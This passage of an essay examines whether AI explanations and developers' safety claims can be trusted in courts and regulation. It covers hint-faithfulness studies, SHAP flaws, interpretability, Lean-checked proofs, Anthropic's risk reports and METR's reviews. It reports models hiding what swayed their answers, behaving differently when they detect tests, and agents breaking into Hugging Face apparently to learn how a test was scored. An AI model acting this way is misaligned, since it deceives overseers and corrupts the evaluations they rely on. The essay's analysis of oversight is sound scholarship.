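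All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 did this the most, choosing the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when given no hint. Most models followed complex hints without mentioning them only slightly more often than chance would explain. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning nearly always mentioned them.

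This helps with detecting a model that is carrying out a complicated plan, but it is less useful in court, where the worrying influences are often simple. A model needs no calculation to follow a note saying that the detective thinks the man in the photograph is the defendant. The chain of thought may therefore be fairly reliable about how a model worked out a trust's investment losses, but least reliable about whether someone's suggestion swayed it.

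Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote about a hint when they could have followed it without mentioning it. This looks like a habit from training, and the researchers warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a system that monitors their reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem without them. It describes one sign of the problem, in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with different reasoning. An opposing lawyer could test for this in a few minutes by asking whether one river is longer than another, then swapping the names to see whether the model argues the reverse.

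In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make the strongest criticism of the hint tests. They argue that any explanation in words must leave things out, so a missing hint may show that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many cases the answer changed, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint. They also had models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small Gemma model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Repetition made little difference when the hint was a visual mark or hidden in a label.

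Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still contain real reasoning. For a defendant, though, an omission can be as harmful as a lie. If the detective's opinion decided the match, an explanation that described only the shape of the jaw, however accurately, would leave out the fact the defense most needed. The defendant also normally gets only one explanation, not sixteen.

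### Explanations fitted afterwards

Credit-scoring models and many other systems produce no written reasoning. Developers often use feature attribution for these, in which a separate program scores each fact in the input by how much it contributed to the result. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. It starts with the model's average output when none of the facts are known, reveals the facts one at a time, and records how far each one moves the average. The order affects the result, so a fact's score is its average effect over every possible order. When there are many facts, there are too many orders to try, so SHAP estimates the score.

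Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show with a tiny model how this can mislead. Their model has two yes-or-no inputs. Suppose that it scores loan applicants, and that the inputs are whether the applicant has a steady job and whether she owns a car:

| Steady job | Car | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
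| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

An applicant has both, so she gets a 1. Her job alone guarantees this, and the car makes no difference to anyone with a job. The average of all four outputs is 0.75. If SHAP reveals the job first, the average rises by 0.25 to 1, and the car then adds nothing. If it reveals the car first, the average rises by 0.5 to 1.25, and the job then lowers it by 0.25. The final scores are

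job: (0.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 0

car: (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

The applicant would wrongly conclude that her car had helped her and her job had not mattered, when losing the job would change her result and selling the car would not.

A SHAP score does not reliably show what would have changed a decision, which is what people usually want to know after a bad one. The EU's Court of Justice had this sort of information in mind when it considered what Dun & Bradstreet should tell CK, the woman whom a phone company had turned down because of Dun & Bradstreet's credit assessment. A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores are still correct about averages, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes roughly this view. It traces many failures to choices that users never state, such as what the tool assumes about a missing fact, and argues that each failure occurs when someone uses a method to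 answer a question it was not designed for.

The problem extends beyond tiny models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for models as complex as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. They found that running the model many times can work better, as it did with randomNum. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model. The scores correlated modestly with the size of each feature's effect (0.26 to 0.28), but not reliably with its direction. A defendant who learned that his age mattered, but not whether it counted for or against him, would struggle to contest the decision.

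Attribution might still be useful if it helped experts notice mistakes. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases between them. The reviewers saw either a model's risk score alone or the score with an explanation from one of eight versions of the method behind SHAP. None improved the reviewers' performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. An expert witness who consulted such an explanation might therefore testify more confidently without being more accurate.

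### Readings of internal activity

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for "features" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they affected one another. They tested a trace by altering a feature and checking whether the output changed as expected. For example, when the model was naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its feature for Texas with the one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A successful test like this is much better evidence of what caused an answer than a plausible description is.

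Anthropic's researchers used the method to study how the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One set of features estimated the sum's approximate size while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating what people write, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

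The model answered correctly but gave a false explanation. It need not have intended to deceive, and a person who instantly recognizes a face might be no better at explaining how. But the example shows why a court cannot infer from a model's correct answer that its explanation is also correct.

The same tools sometimes distinguished real from invented reasoning. When the model found the square root of 0.64, its features represented the step it described, taking the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the tools found no sign of in its internal activity. If someone gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

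Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only part of the computation, even for short prompts, and might have introduced patterns that were not in the model. A person needed several hours to understand what the tools showed about a prompt of a few dozen words, and a police report is far longer.

Tools have improved since then, but Karvonen and colleagues found that three recent ones did not help AI models predict another model's ordinary behavior. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether a particular change to a prompt would alter the other model's behavior. In some trials it saw only the conversation. In others it could also use a tool that answers questions about the other model's internal activity, one that describes the activity in words, or one that breaks it into features. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and they still didn't help after another AI model had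 spent a night trying to find better ways to use them.

The outputs usually mentioned both the detail that mattered and the behavior it caused, but hardly ever connected them. For the tool that describes activity in words, only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered included an explicit statement that one caused the other. An expert using such a tool in a face-matching case might learn that the network had detected both a scar and a match, but not whether the scar had led to the match.

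All three tools had worked well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something, such as a secret word. These secrets stand out because nothing in the conversation would explain them. Researchers can therefore sometimes use interpretability tools to find that a model contains something it should not, but they cannot yet confirm that a stated reason produced a particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues used the tools only to read the model's activity, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment whose result they wanted to predict. An expert who could alter the activity, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas, might learn more.

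### What an imperfect explanation is good for

People can make good use of an explanation that is often incomplete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how useful by asking whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. For instance, a model might decide that a patient has heart disease and give the patient's age as the main reason. An observer who believes this should expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient. Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without the explanation:

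gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of mistakes across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. For comparison, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% eliminates 25% of mistakes. The models' explanations therefore contained information about how they decided.

The explanations could also be badly wrong. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% led all five AI predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

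This example supports the defense of imperfect explanations, because the researchers could check the stated principle against the second case and see that the model didn't follow it. A signer who says only that a system is reliable gives an opponent no such principle to test.

The defense can also check an explanation against the evidence in the case. Suppose a model's explanation for matching the faces in two photographs is that both have a scar above the left eye. If one photograph shows no scar, either the model misread the image or the scar was not its real reason. In both cases the match has lost its stated support and the defense has a reason to investigate further, although the match might still be right, as 95 was. If both photographs show the scar, the court should not be much reassured, since the model may have relied on something else.

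It is less clear whether the model is the best source of its own explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such an advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of changes to a prompt. A model trained on another model's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the other model did. The two studies used different tasks, so both results may be right. A careful opponent of relying on a human's word would ask the model for its reasons and also have someone else investigate.

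None of these experiments tested human experts in the same way, so they do not show that people are more honest about their reasons than models are. Dror's fingerprint examiners probably could not have reported that the computer's list had influenced them. But unlike a human expert, a model has nothing to lose by lying, so its explanation deserves little trust on its own.

But the defense can rerun a model, as it can a DNA program. It can delete the detective's opinion from the prompt and see whether the model still reports a match. One rerun would not be enough, because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt when they tested predictions, and a court should expect something similar.

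### Checkable certificates

Some outputs can be checked without a trustworthy person vouching for them or a faithful explanation from the model. If a program outputs 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm the answer, regardless of how the program found them, how often it has been wrong before, or who sells the program. The two factors act as a certificate, which is information that comes with an answer and lets other people check that the answer is right.

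Mathematical proofs can work in the same way, even when nobody can follow them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows logically from what has already been proved.

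Lean's users certified the proof the next day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the files proved exactly that statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

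Two of the checkers also come with proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that the standard theory of sets is sound.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein did his own check at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, and that a second kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. He published his scripts so that others could repeat the check.

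Rubinstein also began writing a human-readable account. His draft of November 22 was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before they had a full explanation of why. Alpöge worked for the company whose product found the proof, a conflict of interest much like Perlin's, but this gave nobody a reason to doubt the result.

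A person still had to decide that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer cannot settle that. But a number theorist can read and dispute a short statement far more easily than they could vouch for 17 million lines.

### Why a DNA match has no certificate

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would follow from definitions and axioms, so everything needed to check it could go into a file. Whether Hunter Anderson's DNA was on a gun depends instead on what happened to the gun. The peaks on a DNA chart could appear even if he never touched it, however unlikely that is. No calculation from those peaks can rule this out or show that the technician swabbed the right gun.

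Developers could in principle provide a certificate proving that a DNA program's code correctly carries out its published formulas. This proof would have answered much of what the defense wanted to know in Pickett's case, and would have exposed a hidden function like the one in FST if the published method did not include it. But it would not show that the formulas describe real mixtures well, that two people rather than three had left the DNA, or that a faint peak was not noise. STRmix and TrueAllele might both have carried out their formulas correctly when they gave opposite impressions of the DNA on the same plastic bag.

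A diagnosis has the same problem. A biopsy may later confirm that a shadow on a scan was cancer, but it provides new evidence from the patient's body that no program could have derived from the scan. Neural networks add another difficulty, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do. A computer can confirm that a network multiplied its weights correctly, but nobody has written a definition of "the same face" that the computer could use to check the network's answer.

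## Developers vouching for their own frontier models

No certificate can prove that a general-purpose AI model is safe either, since its safety depends on what people ask of it and what it then does. The public mostly has to rely on the companies' own statements. A company releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, usually publishes a system card that describes the company's tests and their results. Some companies also publish risk reports, which cover all their models and assess how likely those models are to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The developer is therefore the signer, as Perlin was for TrueAllele, but no judge decides whether its evidence is good enough.

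### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on August 14, 2026, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, the company assessed four categories of risk and raised its rating for two of them, though neither went above "low". One was misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting. The other was known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests.

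A third category was automated research, the risk that AI speeds up its own development faster than people can make it safe. Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low" but was less sure of it, because its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products.

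The company missed the classifier gap for almost a year, even though it was a failure of procedure, which is the easiest thing for a signer to check. A "low" rating for catastrophic risk is much harder to check. TrueAllele's developers could count false positives, but there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count, so the rating is an expert opinion about the future.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and often criticizes the companies that build it, was grateful for how much alarming information Anthropic had volunteered. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, he made his approval conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which an outside reader cannot check.

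### What a false statement costs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on such statements. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

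California's SB 53 does not require any executive to sign or swear to a developer's risk assessment. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for a violation, and the maximum is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as "large". The law rightly exempts honest mistakes, but the attorney general would need internal records to show that a statement was unreasonable. The EU's AI Act gives its regulator more ways to check a developer's claims, since the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

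### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best available check on the August report came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they let it use their models for free.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff compared redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) was more critical of the February 2026 report, concluding in May that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing.

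Anthropic gave METR much better access for the August report. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes, they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They also read the private version of the risk report.

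The public and private versions gave different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

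The public wording was true of the central estimate, but it would also have been true of an estimate of 1.2, so it understated the acceleration without containing a false number. If California had sued over the wording, Anthropic could have cited its private concern that the estimate might be too high, and a court would probably have found the statement reasonable.

METR and Anthropic disagreed more about the speed of research than about immediate danger. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR's staff agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

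### The evidence that METR could not publish

METR published its own estimate the same day. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

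The public part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Someone with only these numbers could not rule out that progress had barely accelerated.

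According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), notes that the redacted material included the staff's reasons for thinking that AI was mainly responsible for the continued acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version.

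Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

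METR had in effect become a second signer, more independent than Perlin because it did not own the product and took no fee. By Hardwig's standard, a reader could reasonably believe METR's conclusion because its staff had seen the evidence, but the reader still had to take their word for what the evidence showed.

### Trade secrets and the danger of a race

Anthropic justifies its secrecy partly as Cybergenetics did for TrueAllele, by saying that competitors would benefit from disclosure. Wexler replied that a defendant is not a competitor. That is a good objection when a company refuses to show its evidence to an evaluator, but a weaker one to redactions in a public report, which competitors can also read.

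Anthropic also has an argument that Cybergenetics lacked. A rival that copied TrueAllele would take customers from Cybergenetics but leave the public no worse off. If other AI companies learned from Anthropic how to speed up their research, however, everyone might have less time to prepare for more dangerous models. For this reason, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

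But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an outsider cannot tell how much it removed for safety and how much for profit. Neither motive justifies hiding the evidence from a regulator who is bound to keep it secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

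METR's access resembled that of a defense expert under a protective order. The main difference was who controlled the process:

| | Protective order in a criminal case | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The defense | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who decides what the inspector may see | A judge, if the parties disagree | Anthropic, which could decline individual requests |
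| Who decides what stays secret | A judge | Anthropic |
| Who can weigh the secret evidence | The judge and, at a trial, the jury | Only METR and Anthropic |

The arrangement had one clear advantage over the STRmix inspections in New Jersey, which was that readers knew roughly what was missing. Adams could only hint at flaws that confidentiality agreements kept him from describing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

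METR's other agreements gave Anthropic more control over the text. When METR summarized its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. For that evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had only ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of a review of the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

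Heavy redaction can sometimes be avoided. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's staff stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, and evidence on that question probably helps competitors less than evidence about how to speed up research.

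### A signed statement to investors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's rules for risk reports and outside reviews. As Cotra explains, the policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

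In the week of METR's assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended S-1 on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Unlike a risk report, an S-1 needs the signatures of the company's top officers and a majority of its directors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue those people over a material falsehood or omission without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The officers and directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement.

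Anthropic had newer data in November than in August, so the stronger wording does not prove that it was more candid with investors. But only people who buy the shares can sue those who signed, so anyone else affected by the model has to rely on California's attorney general to act.

### Why a test record shows less

The developers of a DNA program such as STRmix know roughly what it will have to analyze, so they can report an error rate for each kind of mixture. A general-purpose model has no such fixed range of inputs. One person asks it for a recipe, and another gives it control of a company's servers. A third spends a week looking for a prompt that gets past its safeguards, whereas DNA samples aren't designed to exploit weaknesses in STRmix.

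The number of uses also matters. Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and none leads to serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million. If people have a billion conversations with the model, up to 3,000 could cause serious harm. Even this limit assumes that the test conversations were typical of real ones.

Test results also go out of date quickly. In Caneiro's case, the experts argued for years about two versions of STRmix. While METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic published system cards for two models, Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Opus 5.5 a few weeks later. METR's verdict on the models as of mid-July arrived about sixteen weeks after that date. Some results for an old model may apply to its successor, but no one can show which without testing the new model.

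A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do this, but a language model can learn it in training. Researchers found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. In 2026, METR raised the same concern about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test that July, and concluded that they seemed to have done it mainly to learn how the test was scored.

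This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence than bad behavior, though it does not prove that a particular model is hiding dangerous behavior. If a model tries to deceive its testers, the developer has learned something alarming, whether or not the model knew about the test. But a model that behaves well in a test might not do the same with a real user, and its own explanation cannot settle the matter because models often leave out what influenced them.

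### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the AI policy publication Transformer. One proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

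The public knows that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two only because METR spent eleven weeks at the company, but METR needed an invitation. A government evaluator would be a stronger inspector because it would not need one. Anthropic has given up a little control by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, but the trust is still part of the company's governance.

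Permanent evaluators could also become too close to the people they inspect, and each one could leak or steal valuable secrets. There may be too few qualified people who do not already work for the companies or hope to. Even a skilled evaluator mostly sees records the company made. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. For the November assessment, it neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

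### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would have to persuade a regulator that its evidence was good enough, much as a party offering expert testimony has to persuade a judge under Rule 702. This requirement would strengthen the regulator and give whoever vouches for the model a reason to prepare better evidence.

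Requiring a regulator's approval would delay all models, including useful ones, and could favor developers in countries without such a rule. Because new versions come out weeks apart, the regulator would have to rush each approval or exempt versions it considered minor. An approval might also give the public the same false comfort that Green found in human oversight of government algorithms.

A rule about release also doesn't cover the danger METR was investigating. A model can speed up a company's research for months before any customer uses it, and the company may never release it. To cover that danger, the regulator would need power over internal use, which would be much more intrusive.

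A regulator could also require developers to explain their models' behavior, and refuse any model whose developer could not. No developer can yet fully explain the behavior of any frontier model, so a strict version of this rule would ban them all, and a weaker version would leave the regulator relying on test results again.

### Developer liability

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This would strengthen the signer's assurance because the company would have more to lose. An injured person might not have to prove that an executive had lied, which was the main obstacle to holding Mosher responsible for Cybercheck. The company would also have a reason to look for faults that no inspector had thought of.

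But liability applies only after the harm, and only if someone can trace the harm to the model. A company worth $100 billion also loses no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $100 billion one, so the threat of liability is weakest for the catastrophes that risk reports are about. Developers could buy insurance, but insurers would have as much trouble estimating the risk as everyone else.

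Liability can also encourage concealment, as it may have done at the Post Office. A developer that expects lawsuits may write less in its risk reports, and Anthropic might not have voluntarily disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers if each affected month had exposed it to a claim. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by treating companies that report faults promptly more leniently, and by letting evaluators see the records whether or not anyone has sued.
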